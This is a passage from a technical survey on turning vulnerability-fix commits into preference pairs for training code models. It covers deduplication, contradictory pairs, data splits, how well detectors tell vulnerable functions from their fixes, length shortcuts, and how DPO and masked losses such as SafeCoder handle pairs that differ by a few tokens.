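The first commit gives a pair with B chosen and A rejected. The second gives a pair with C chosen and B rejected, because B still allows a one-byte overflow. Both pairs rank the versions correctly, and DPO can learn from both, as it can from the two-step XFS repair. A detector can't be trained on both because it needs a single label for B, either vulnerable or safe.

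Sequences like this are fairly common. In Ouchebara and Dupont's set of 14,891 C and C++ pairs, developers changed about 9% of the fixed versions again because of a later CVE. The later flaw may be unrelated to the first, in which case the middle version fully repaired the first flaw.

Now suppose B caused problems for users, so the developers reverted the change, and the corpus mistakenly lists the revert as a security fix. This adds a pair with A chosen and B rejected, the reverse of the first pair. If the corpus has $m$ copies of the correct pair and $n$ copies of the reversed one, all with the same prompt, they act like label smoothing with $\varepsilon = n/(m+n)$, so the target probability that B is better than A is $m/(m+n)$. With one copy of each, the target is 0.5, and the model learns no preference for or against the check. If backports supply three copies of the reversed pair and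 there is still only one correct pair, the target falls to 0.25, and the model learns to prefer the version without the check.

In other cases, both pairs are correct within their project, but one would train a model to write insecure code. For example, the developers might move the length check from `set_label` into all its callers. The new `set_label` is safe in that project, but its text is the same as version A. A pair made from that change would train a model to remove a check, because nothing in the function shows that the callers now perform it. It is best to discard such a pair.

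### How copies and contradictions affect training

A pair that occurs ten times gets ten times the weight of a pair that occurs once in each pass through the data, which encourages the model to memorise it. Duplication also makes the amount of training on each weakness depend on accidents of record-keeping, such as how many old releases a project maintains. Jingxuan He and colleagues also repeated examples when they trained SafeCoder, but they deliberately chose rare ones.

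There is less evidence about this harm than about inflated scores. Croft and colleagues note that bias from copies within a training set is hard to measure through a model's performance. They could measure the effect of contradictory labels, which depended on how many there were. In D2A, 47% of the entries had an exact copy with the opposite label, and LineVul learned nothing useful from the dataset, scoring 0. After they removed the conflicts from both the training and test sets, LineVul scored 0.748. Most of that gain probably came from duplicates, given how far the score fell when they removed the duplicates. In BigVul, where only about 0.1% of entries conflicted, removing the conflicts raised the score from 0.826 to 0.833.

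For most preference sets, a few contradictory pairs are probably a smaller problem for training than wrong labels or unrelated edits. Leaked copies are a serious problem for testing even when the training goes well, because the score doesn't reliably measure how well it went.

### A procedure for removing duplicates

The following procedure works on whole pairs, so that it doesn't separate a function from its repair.

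1. Normalise a copy of each function by removing comments and white space. Use this copy only for matching, and train on the original text, after deleting any spaces at the ends of lines. In Python, keep the indentation, because some repairs do nothing but move a line into an `if` block.
2. Compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the normalised text, for each half. Discard pairs whose halves have the same hash. If several pairs have the same two hashes in the same order, keep the earliest and record the other commits and CVE numbers with it.
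3. Find near-duplicates by comparing vulnerable versions with vulnerable versions and fixed versions with fixed versions. Give similar pairs a shared group number instead of deleting them.
4. Put pairs from the same commit in one group as well, and record the project. Treat forks and renamed repositories as one project, and limit the number of pairs from any single commit or project.
5. Look for contradictions by drawing an arrow from each rejected version to the chosen one. Keep chains such as A → B → C. If the arrows form a loop, such as A → B → A, read the commits and delete the reversed pair, or delete the whole loop if the right order remains unclear.
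6. Sort the groups by the date of their earliest commit, and use the oldest for training and the newest for testing.

The first two steps need only a few lines of Python, plus a function that removes comments:

```python
def fingerprint(code):
    text = re.sub(r"\s+", "", remove_comments(code))
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()

key = (fingerprint(rejected), fingerprint(chosen))
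```

Zhang and Chen started with 35,849 entries labelled vulnerable. Comparing the files byte for byte left 30,980 distinct functions. Normalising them, by ignoring comments and differences in white space, left the 25,807 mentioned above, so the exact comparison had found fewer than half of the copies.

### Why near-duplicate removal can break pairs

The usual tools for removing near-duplicates compare individual functions, and the two functions in a fix pair are often more alike than any other two in the corpus. Ouchebara and Dupont split functions into tokens (names, numbers and symbols) and treat two functions as near-duplicates if at least 80% of the five-token sequences that occur in either function occur in both.

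The check in `set_label` adds 15 tokens in one place. It breaks up four of the old five-token sequences and creates 19 new ones. If no sequence occurs twice, a function of $N$ tokens and its repaired version therefore have a similarity of

$$J = \frac{N-8}{N+15}.$$

`set_label` has 41 tokens, so the similarity is 33/56, or 59%, and the tool would keep both versions. The same repair in a 100-token function gives a similarity of exactly 80%, and the tool would delete one version. In a 367-token function, the similarity is 94%. A builder who applied this threshold to every function separately would keep the pairs with short functions and lose most of those with long ones. PrimeVul would lose especially many pairs, because its builders accepted only pairs whose two versions share at least 80% of their text.

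Ouchebara and Dupont avoid this by deleting only exact copies and using near-duplicates to form groups and plan the split. Croft and colleagues likewise counted near-duplicates only among functions with the same label, because a small change can make a function safe.

Even exact matching can break pairs if it deduplicates the two functions in a pair separately. In the `set_label` example, version B occurs in two pairs, so deleting one of its copies leaves either A or C without a partner. Bian and colleagues lost 1,643 pairs from MegaVul because deduplication had removed one function from each. In ReVeal, a smaller corpus with 2,240 vulnerable functions, they deleted both copies of 351 functions that had contradictory labels. Deleting both copies makes sense for training a detector, but with preference data it could remove many legitimate two-step repairs.

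### Splitting by date and by project

Splitting by date imitates real use, in which a model trained on old fixes is applied to new code. It also prevents what Ding and colleagues call time travel, where a model is trained on a fix and then tested on the older, vulnerable version. But copies can still appear on both sides of the split, because a project may backport a fix or patch its copy of a library years after the original was fixed. Ouchebara and Dupont therefore removed any function from the later sets if an earlier set contained a near-duplicate. This excluded 4,517 functions and left no test function with a near-duplicate in the training set.

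A split by project keeps each project entirely in either the training set or the test set. Unlike a split by date, it tests whether the model has learned more than the habits and helper functions of the projects it was trained on. However, splitting by project name can still put the same project in both sets. For example, Zhang and Chen's merged corpus counts `linux` and `linux-2.6` as separate projects.

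Strict splitting leaves much less data. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) describes a version of PrimeVul with no project in more than one set and only one function from each commit. Excluding functions that a code-analysis tool could not process, this version has 1,122 functions from 275 repositories. That may be enough for testing but is small for training. A builder can be less strict with the training data, where an extra near-duplicate does little harm if it has no counterpart in the test set.

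A test set from another source is a useful check. Li, Bui and colleagues built one with no overlap with the training corpora. They used a language model to filter real examples, had language models write new ones for weaknesses that had too few, and had people check them all. Ouchebara and Dupont put the synthetic share at 82%. A detector that scored 0.776 on BigVul's own test data scored 0.519 on the new set, and one trained on CVEfixes fell from 0.713 to 0.607. Duplicates are only one possible reason for these drops, since the new set is also mostly synthetic and has more accurate labels and a different mix of weaknesses.

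None of these splits can remove code that a language model saw in pretraining. Ouchebara and Dupont add new CVEs to VulSpot every month so that researchers can test models on vulnerabilities disclosed after their training data ends. This keeps the repair out of the training data, but the vulnerable function may have been public for years.

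## Whether models can tell the vulnerable version from the fixed one

Preference training relies on a model being able to learn why the fixed version of a function is safer, but the training loss does not test this. The two versions are different texts, so a model can always learn to prefer one of them. If fixed versions share some superficial feature, it can get most pairs right without learning anything about security. The best evidence of which differences models detect in fix pairs comes from vulnerability detection, where a model classifies a single function as vulnerable or not.

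### PrimeVul's pairwise test

Ding and colleagues test detectors on both halves of each PrimeVul pair. The detector judges each version separately and never sees them side by side. For `set_label`, the two verdicts can combine in four ways:

| Outcome | Verdict without the length check | Verdict with the length check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Vulnerable | Safe |
| Both flagged | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
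| Both cleared | Safe | Safe |
| Reversed | Safe | Vulnerable |

A detector succeeds on a pair only if it labels both versions correctly. This is much stricter than F1, the usual score for detectors, which combines the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable with the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags. A detector that flags every function gets an F1 of 0.67 on a set of pairs but gets no pairs right.

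The first results, in 2024, were poor. StarCoder2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, had an F1 of 68% when Ding and colleagues trained and tested it on BigVul. When they used PrimeVul instead, it labeled both versions correctly in 2.3% of pairs and called both safe in 88.3%. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4 got 12.9% of pairs right, compared with 22.7% for random guessing.

Random guessing is not quite a fair comparison, because it also reverses about a quarter of the pairs, and GPT-4 reversed only 8.3%. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, correct for this by subtracting the share of reversed pairs from the share of correct ones. A detector that flags functions at random with probability $p$ gets $p(1-p)$ of the pairs right and reverses the same share, so its net score is zero for any $p$. The net score also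 determines accuracy, the share of individual verdicts that are right:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{correct} - \text{reversed}}{2}$$

GPT-4's net score was 4.6 percentage points, equivalent to 52.3% accuracy. Its main problem was giving both versions the same verdict, which it did in 79% of the pairs.

### Scores in 2026

Newer models still do badly when they see only the function. Cichoń and Dmitruk gave seven of them 200 PrimeVul pairs, with room for long reasoning and three attempts at each function. Grok 4.3 got 18% of the pairs right, the small open model Qwen3-8B 17%, Claude Opus 4.8 9% and GPT-5.2 8%. With only 200 pairs, each figure is uncertain by about five percentage points. The researchers also tested the models on a larger set of 1,000 pairs, 423 of them from PrimeVul:

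| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 |

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2 rarely reversed a pair, so when they gave the two versions different verdicts, they were usually right. Qwen3-8B got more pairs right than Opus 4.8 but also reversed about six times as many.

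A model that flags both versions is not always wrong, since the fixed version may still have a flaw. The function alone is often not enough to tell whether it is vulnerable. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not measure how well people do on these pairs, so it is hard to say how high a good detector should score.

Some detectors look up information about known vulnerabilities and add it to the prompt. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) compared five of these on PrimeVul's pairs, using the same pool of 22 open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Vul-RAG had the best result, 22%. It collects the causes and repairs of past vulnerabilities, then has the model check whether a function shows one of the causes without the matching repair. VulTriage, which retrieves descriptions of CWE types, reached 21%, and the best results for the other three were between 12% and 17%.

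Kaniewski and colleagues then built Vul-RAG's collection from the test pairs themselves, so it always contained a description of the relevant flaw. The average rose to 51%, and the best model, Qwen3.6-27B, reached 73%. Finding relevant information is therefore a large part of the difficulty. But even with that description in the collection, the average model misclassified at least one version in about half of the pairs.

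VulTriage's developers report 33.8% with GPT-4o. In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) could not reproduce that figure, and they got between 14% and 26% with three newer open models. Their detector feeds the language model's internal activations to a probe, a small classifier trained on PrimeVul, instead of asking the model for a verdict. With the open model GLM-5.3-Flash, the probe got 22.3% of the pairs right and reversed only 2.3%, for an accuracy of 60.0%. Across the three models, the probe was 7.4 to 8.7 points more accurate than direct answers to the same prompts. The activations evidently contain some information about the difference between the two versions that the models' answers do not use, and further training might make use of it.

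Ordinary fine-tuning on PrimeVul does not reliably teach models to tell vulnerable code from its fixed version. *MiST*, a 2026 paper on training models for cybersecurity, reports that a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got 2.8% of pairs correct with one prompt and 13.5% with another. A fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got 5.2% and 18.2%.

The highest result that Cichoń and Dmitruk cite is 64%, from a system of several agents that first writes a specification of how the code should behave. These comparisons don't include the strongest models of late 2026 and are a poor guide to how well agents perform when they can run code, as the one Zhang and Chen used to attack functions could.

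### ReVD: preference training for detection

Wen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Vulnerability Detection of LLMs via Curriculum Preference Optimization*, used preference training to make models better at this task. In each preference pair used to train their system, ReVD, the two answers are explanations of a function rather than code.

Fix pairs come without explanations, so a language model writes them. It gets the diff, the commit message and the CVE and CWE details. It explains how the flaw in the old version can occur, and then works back from the repair to explain why the new version is safe. The result is a set of about 28,000 examples, which Wen and colleagues use in two stages:

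1. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to explain the old function, the new function and the diff, with equal weight on each.
2. Three rounds of preference training concentrate on the model's weak points. Before each round, the researchers measure its accuracy on each type of weakness. If it is right 80% of the time on one type, each example of that type has a 20% chance of selection; if it is right 30% of the time, the chance is 70%. The examples cover three tasks of increasing difficulty: finding the vulnerable line, tracing how the program reaches it and explaining the root cause. The chosen answer explains the vulnerable code, and the rejected answer comes from the fixed code.

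The loss is a relative of DPO called identity preference optimization. With $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ defined as for DPO, the loss for one pair is

$$\left(\Delta_w - \Delta_l - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers grows. Wen and colleagues used a loss that is lowest when the gap is exactly $1/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a positive number they set. They chose this loss to limit overfitting, because they had few vulnerabilities to train on.

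The gains were modest on PrimeVul and larger on SVEN. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the best of three base models, they were:

| Training | PrimeVul accuracy | PrimeVul net score | SVEN accuracy | SVEN net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the original labels | 51.0% | 2.1 | 50.0% | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning on explanations | 55.8% | 11.5 | 54.2% | 8.4 |
| Explanations and preference training | 58.0% | 16.1 | 63.7% | 27.4 |

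Averaged over the three models, preference training added 2.0 points of accuracy on PrimeVul and 4.5 on SVEN. The explanations had already added more on both datasets. Wen and colleagues did not train on SVEN, so the skill seems to carry over to other data, though SVEN and PrimeVul share two source corpora and some of SVEN's functions may have been in the training data.

The curriculum mattered less for this model. Giving every example a 50% chance of selection lowered its accuracy on PrimeVul by 0.6 points. Using one task instead of three lowered it by 0.9 points, compared with about four points for each of the other two models. Using more than three rounds made the results worse.

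ReVD shows that preference training on fix pairs can improve a model's judgement of code, but not that the model would write safer code, since neither training stage trains it to produce the fixed function.

### Fix reversal

Some detectors do worse than random guessing at telling the two versions apart. Bian and colleagues use the term "fix reversal" for when a detector gives the fixed version a higher vulnerability score than the vulnerable one. They measure it with PairRank, the percentage of pairs in which the vulnerable version gets the higher score, counting a tie as half, so random guessing would give 50%.

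CodeBERT, a small language model for code, had a PairRank of 41.9% on PrimeVul's 564 test pairs after training as a detector. Three similar models scored between 42.3% and 45.6%. CodeBERT did worst on the repairs that added the most code:

| Change in length | Pairs | CodeBERT's PairRank |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version shorter | 64 | 50.8% |
| Up to 2% longer | 176 | 48.9% |
| 2% to 5% longer | 89 | 43.8% |
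| 5% to 15% longer | 119 | 34.9% |
| More than 15% longer | 91 | 25.8% |

Bian and colleagues trace this to a shortcut based on length. In PrimeVul's training set, only 0.27% of the shortest fifth of functions are vulnerable, compared with 9.38% of the longest fifth. A detector can therefore do well by giving longer functions higher scores. But in 81.1% of the training pairs, the fixed version is longer than the vulnerable one, so scoring by length usually ranks the fixed version as more likely to be vulnerable.

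The usual scores do not show this because most test functions do not belong to a pair. One common score is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen vulnerable function scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Ranking functions by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.813, not far below CodeBERT's 0.836, but a PairRank of only 13.6%.

One of the pairs comes from code that reads ZIP files in SerenityOS, an operating system. The fix adds checks on the lengths of the file name and another field. CodeBERT flagged the fixed function as vulnerable but not the original. It also flagged the unfixed function after Bian and colleagues inserted wordless comments of the same length as the fix.

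To separate the effect of length from the effect of the repair, they treat the detector's score $s$ as depending on the code's content $c$ and its length $L$. The difference between the scores of the old and new versions then has two parts:

$$s_{\text{old}} - s_{\text{new}} = \underbrace{s(c_{\text{old}}, L_{\text{new}}) - s(c_{\text{new}}, L_{\text{new}})}_{\text{effect of content}} + \underbrace{s(c_{\text{old}}, L_{\text{old}}) - s(c_{\text{old}}, L_{\text{new}})}_{\text{effect of length}}$$

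The term $s(c_{\text{old}}, L_{\text{new}})$ is the score the old code would get if it were as long as the new code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old version scores 0.30 and the fixed version 0.40, and that adding comments to the old version until it is as long as the fixed one raises its score to 0.50. The content effect is then +0.10, so the detector responds correctly to the repair. But the length effect is −0.20, which makes the total −0.10 and produces a reversal.

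Bian and colleagues ran this comparison on 133 pairs in which the repair had lengthened the function. They padded the functions with real comments from unrelated code, after removing any that mentioned matters such as errors, bounds or safety. The results are PairRank percentages:

| Comparison | CodeBERT | UniXcoder | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version and fixed version, unchanged | 12 | 28 | 22 | 19 |
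| Same padding added to both | 20 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| Old version padded to equal length | 83 | 49 | 56 | 77 |
| Old version padded until it is the longer one | 91 | 59 | 70 | 89 |

Padding both versions with comments changed little, so the presence of comments alone does not explain the result. Padding only the old version reversed how CodeBERT and CodeT5 ranked the two versions in most pairs. When both versions were the same length, UniXcoder and GraphCodeBERT performed close to chance, which suggests that they had learned little about the repairs themselves.

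The figures depend on the type of padding. CodeBERT's 83% at equal length fell to 71% when the padding was unused variables, 51% when it was comments written by a language model, and 28% when it was comments made only of hyphens. Length clearly influences these detectors, but the test does not precisely measure how well they recognise a repair.

The remedy, called CFVul, changes how the detector reads, trains and scores. CodeBERT normally reads only the first 510 tokens of a function and misses any repair further down, so CFVul reads the whole function in overlapping windows. During training, it compares the two halves of each pair as if they had the same length, with the loss

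$$-\log \sigma\big(f(\text{old}) - f(\text{fixed})\big),$$

where $f$ is the detector's score before conversion to a probability. This is the same Bradley-Terry formula that DPO uses, with vulnerability scores in place of rewards. When CFVul scores a new function, it averages the results over 32 fixed lengths instead of using the true one.

CFVul raised CodeBERT's PairRank from 41.9% to 59.4%, and from 25.8% to 48.4% for repairs that added more than 15%. Without the pair loss, it was 39.0%. The improved detector still orders about two in five pairs wrongly, and the result comes from a single training run.

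### The length cue in preference training

The detectors learned mostly from unpaired functions, where longer functions are more often vulnerable. Preference training compares two versions of the same function, and the longer version is usually the fixed one. A model that relied on length would therefore learn the opposite association and prefer longer code.

Always preferring the longer version gives the right order in 86.4% of PrimeVul's test pairs, counting ties as half. During DPO, developers often track how frequently a model prefers the chosen answer. On these pairs, a model could score 85% and look successful by relying on length alone.

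Three results from detection suggest that training on pairs does push models in this direction. Bian and colleagues varied the weight of CFVul's pair loss and measured how the change in length within a pair correlated with the change in vulnerability score:

| Weight of the pair loss | PairRank | Correlation with added length | AUROC on functions of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 44.1% | +0.17 | 0.685 |
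| 0.2 | 59.4% | −0.05 | 0.675 |
| 0.5 | 64.3% | −0.23 | 0.600 |

At the highest weight, the versions that had grown most tended to get relatively lower vulnerability scores. PairRank was at its best, but the detector had become worse at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones of similar length.

BigVul shows a similar pattern, with 98% of the vulnerable training functions having their fixed versions in the training set as safe examples. CodeBERT's PairRank was 60.2% overall and 82% for the repairs that added the most code. When Bian and colleagues removed the fixed versions from training, those figures fell to 47.8% and 51%.

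Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a probe on the activations of 67 models, using both halves of each pair. When the two versions differed in length by less than 5%, the probe typically scored the vulnerable one higher in 78% of pairs, so it had learned more than length. But on the 125 pairs in which the fix shortened the function, the figure was only 55%, apparently because the probe had learned to treat added code as a sign of safety.

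Length may not explain all of this, because a large repair may be easier to recognise than a small one. None of these results measures length bias in the code written by a model trained with DPO on fix pairs.

The DPO loss does offer its own route to such a bias, because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens. Suppose that training makes the model more familiar with the general style of the corpus, and that this raises the log-probability of every token in both answers by the same small amount $\delta$. If the chosen answer has $n_w$ tokens and the rejected one $n_l$, then

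$$\Delta_w - \Delta_l = \delta\,(n_w - n_l).$$

The repair of `set_label` adds 15 tokens. With $\delta = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the expression inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times 0.2 \times 15 = 0.3$. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.554, although the model has learned nothing specific about length checks. For a repair that adds 100 tokens, the loss would fall to 0.127. Real training changes the probabilities of some tokens much more than others, but the example shows why a falling loss is weak evidence that the model has learned the repair.

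Dividing each change by the number of tokens in the answer would remove this effect, since both averages would equal $\delta$. It would also make a short check count for less in a long function, where most of the tokens averaged are in code that the repair did not touch.

Some extra length is part of the lesson, because a missing check can only be repaired by adding code. The harm comes when the model learns to add any code at all, such as the debug logging in the zstd commit. The padding tests suggest a way to find out which it has learned. After DPO, a developer can compute the model's implied reward for any version and compare pairs like these:

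| Comparison | If the model has learned the repair | If it has learned length |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version and old version | Prefers the fixed version | Prefers the fixed version |
| Old version with and without a neutral comment | No clear preference | Prefers the one with the comment |
| Fixed version and old version padded to the same length | Prefers the fixed version | No clear preference |
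| Old version and a repair that deletes code | Prefers the repair | Prefers the old version |

The first comparison, the one developers usually track, cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The developer should repeat the middle two comparisons with several kinds of padding, because the choice of padding affected CodeBERT so much.

A builder can also change the training data so that length is a less reliable sign of which version is fixed. In about 820 of PrimeVul's 4,354 training pairs, the fixed version is no longer than the vulnerable one, and the builder could give these pairs more weight. Adding comments to the rejected versions would also even out the lengths, but the model might then learn to avoid comments.

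## Training on pairs that differ by a few tokens

The vulnerable and fixed code in a pair are usually almost identical. DPO compares whole answers and works poorly when they are this similar. Much of the training signal can go to tokens unrelated to the repair, and training can make the fixed code less likely even as the loss falls.

### How DPO treats the shared code

Take the second repair of `set_label`, in which the developers correct the comparison that still allowed a one-byte overflow:

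```diff
-    if (len > sizeof(it->label))
+    if (len >= sizeof(it->label))
```

The rest of the function stays the same. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the DPO loss can be split up in the same way. Let $a_t$ be the amount by which training has changed the log-probability of token $t$ in the chosen answer, and $b_t$ the same amount for the rejected answer. If the answers first differ at token $k$, then

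$$\Delta_w - \Delta_l = \sum_{t<k}(a_t - b_t) + (a_k - b_k) + \sum_{t>k}(a_t - b_t).$$

The first sum is always zero. Before the comparison operator, the model predicts the same tokens from the same prompt and the same preceding code, so $a_t$ and $b_t$ are equal. The last sum is not zero, although the tokens in it are also the same. In one answer the model predicts `sizeof` after `len >=`, and in the other it predicts `sizeof` after `len >`, and training can change those two probabilities by different amounts. Some made-up numbers show the effect:

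| Part of the answer | Change in chosen answer | Change in rejected answer | Contribution to $\Delta_w - \Delta_l$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code before the operator | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| The operator itself | +0.6 | −1.4 | 2.0 |
| Code after the operator | −0.8 | −1.8 | 1.0 |
| Total | −0.5 | −3.5 | 3.0 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.554. A third of the improvement comes from code that is identical in both answers. The model has become more likely to write the correct operator when it reaches that point in the function, but the chosen function as a whole is about 61% as likely as before training, since $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$.

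The opening that both versions share cancels out of the loss, but its probability can still change because the same weights produce every token. The loss does not counteract such a change, so when the repair is near the end of a long function, the probability of most of the function can shift uncorrected.

SimPO, a variant of DPO, has a different problem with shared code. It uses no reference model and divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length, so the shared opening no longer cancels when the lengths differ. The first repair of `set_label` lengthens it from 41 tokens to 56. With $\beta = 10$, each unit of log-probability in the opening adds $10/56 = 0.179$ to the chosen answer's score and $10/41 = 0.244$ to the rejected answer's. The loss therefore falls if the opening becomes less likely. The fixed version is usually longer, so most fix pairs would train the model to make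 the shared opening less likely.

### Why the fixed code can become less likely

Pal and colleagues (2024), who introduced the DPO-Positive loss and the Smaug models, studied this problem for answers that differ by a single token. A short calculation shows one way it can happen. At each position, the model gives every possible token a score and converts the scores to probabilities. A small increase in a token's score raises its log-probability in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability.

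Suppose the contexts after `>=` and `>` are so similar that training moves the scores in both of them together. Let $p_w$ be the probability of `sizeof` in the chosen answer and $p_l$ its probability in the rejected one. The chosen answer pushes the score of `sizeof` up by an amount proportional to $1 - p_w$, and the rejected answer pushes it down by an amount proportional to $1 - p_l$. The net push is

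$$(1 - p_w) - (1 - p_l) = p_l - p_w.$$

If the model already assigns `sizeof` a higher probability in the fixed version, with $p_w = 0.95$ and $p_l = 0.90$, the net push is −0.05 and `sizeof` becomes less likely in both versions. One such push is small, but a long function can have hundreds of tokens after the repair.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen answer's probability. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, they show that it doesn't require long answers or large datasets by training models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely.

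Their explanation is geometric. A language model represents the text so far as a vector $h$ and each possible next token $v$ as a vector $W_v$, and the token's score is the dot product of the two. To prefer token $+$ to token $-$, training moves $h$ in the direction $W_+ - W_-$. For a step of size $\eta$, this changes the score of every token $v$ by

$$\eta\, \langle W_v,\; W_+ - W_- \rangle.$$

"No" and "Never" have similar vectors, and subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share. The difference may point towards a third token, which then gains more than "No" does. The same could happen with `>=` and `>`.

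For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with a score called CHES. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the vectors $h$ from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2.$$

Two identical answers score zero, and very different ones usually score far below zero. Pairs with higher scores cause more displacement. In one experiment, preference training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests instead cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented this and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

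That remedy is awkward for fix pairs, because filtering out those with the most similar answers would remove the smallest repairs, which are the least likely to contain unrelated edits.

Later studies have found that DPO often widens the gap between two answers mainly by making the rejected one less likely. *ACPO* (2026) tracked the implied rewards of a model that handles images and text. The chosen answer's reward rose briefly from zero and then declined to about +2, while the rejected answer's fell to −25. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) attributes the imbalance to the shape of the logarithm. Lowering a probability from 0.02 to 0.01 changes its logarithm by 0.69, but raising one from 0.50 to 0.51 changes it by only 0.02. When both answers become less likely, the lost probability goes to answers that are not in the training data.

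Training on one answer also affects similar answers. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one training step on a pair also raised the likelihood of answers similar in meaning to the chosen one, with almost no effect on unrelated answers. In a fix pair, the answer most similar to the rejected code is the chosen code, so making the rejected code less likely could easily make the chosen code less likely too.

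How much this matters for code depends on where the probability goes. It does no harm if it goes to the same check written with a different variable name. But it could also go to the original `set_label`, which has no check, because a pair that contrasts `>=` with `>` gives no information about that version.

The experiments above did not use fix pairs, and the limited evidence from code is less alarming. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* compared ordinary DPO with supervised fine-tuning on synthetic pairs. DPO did not damage the 7-billion-parameter model StarCoder2, but it provided almost no security benefit beyond fine-tuning alone. After DPO, 31.8% of outputs were insecure, compared with 31.6% after fine-tuning alone, and scores on a general coding test were nearly equal.

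DPO-Positive adds a penalty when the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. This would help keep the fixed function likely, but it would also help keep any unrelated edits in the function likely.

### Training on the changed tokens

Methods designed for secure coding treat changed and unchanged code differently. They compare the two versions and give each token a mask value $m_t$, which is 1 if the token is in the changed part and 0 otherwise.

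He and Vechev introduced this approach with SVEN. They leave the model's weights alone and train two short sequences of vectors, one for secure code and one for vulnerable code. Placing the secure sequence before the prompt steers the model towards secure code. For a training function with label $c$ (secure or vulnerable), let $p_c$ be the model's probabilities with the matching sequence, $p_{\bar c}$ its probabilities with the opposite sequence, and $p_0$ those of the original model. All of these depend on the preceding code. The loss has three terms:

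$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} = -\sum_t m_t \log p_c(y_t)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CT}} = -\sum_t m_t \log \frac{p_c(y_t)}{p_c(y_t) + p_{\bar c}(y_t)}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \sum_t (1 - m_t)\, \text{KL}(p_c \,\|\, p_0)$$

The training loss is the sum of three terms, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w_{\text{CT}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{CT}} + w_{\text{KL}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$, where the two weights set the balance. The first term raises the probability of the changed tokens. The second, a contrastive term, makes those tokens more likely with the matching sequence than with the opposite one. The third applies only to unchanged code and keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure the difference between the two probability distributions.

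Like the DPO loss, the contrastive term depends only on relative probability. If a token has probability 0.6 under the secure sequence and 0.2 under the vulnerable one, the loss is 0.288, the same as for 0.06 and 0.02. He and Vechev therefore keep the first term, which raises the token's absolute probability.

SafeCoder, from He and colleagues, changes the model's own weights and does not need a second set of vectors. It uses one loss for the secure answer $y_w$ and another for the vulnerable answer $y_l$:

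$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sec}} = -\sum_t m^w_t \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{vul}} = -\sum_t m^l_t \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(y_{l,t})\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_{w,t})$ is the probability of token $t$ of the secure answer, given the prompt and the preceding tokens, and $m^w$ and $m^l$ are the masks for the two answers. In the RSA example, the masks cover only the key lengths, 2048 and 1024. The second formula, called an unlikelihood loss, is 0.357 if the model gives 1024 a probability of 0.3, and 0.010 if the probability is 0.01. The downward push on the token's score is proportional to its probability, so it fades as the token becomes less likely. DPO's push instead continues until the gap between the whole answers is large.

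To preserve general ability, SafeCoder mixes these examples with 5 to 12 times as many ordinary instructions. He et al. compared this with SVEN's approach at eight settings of the KL weight. SVEN's approach improved security but made the code less likely to work, whereas SafeCoder did well on both.

They also tested SafeCoder without the masks, training on their mined pairs and SVEN's. The share of secure programs fell from 92.1% to 79.9% for StarCoder-1B and from 90.9% to 80.3% for Phi-2, while scores for working code hardly changed. They measured security with CodeQL, which they had also used to select some of the pairs, but this applies equally to the runs with and without masks.

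### Localized preference optimization

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* combines masks with preference training in a method called Localized Preference Optimization (LPO), which is based on SimPO. The loss for one pair, in the notation of Wang, Das and colleagues (2026) in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, amounts to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LPO}} = -\log \sigma(D - \gamma) - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\sum_t (1 - m^w_t) \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t})$$

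$$D = \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\sum_t m^w_t \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t}) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\sum_t m^l_t \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t})$$

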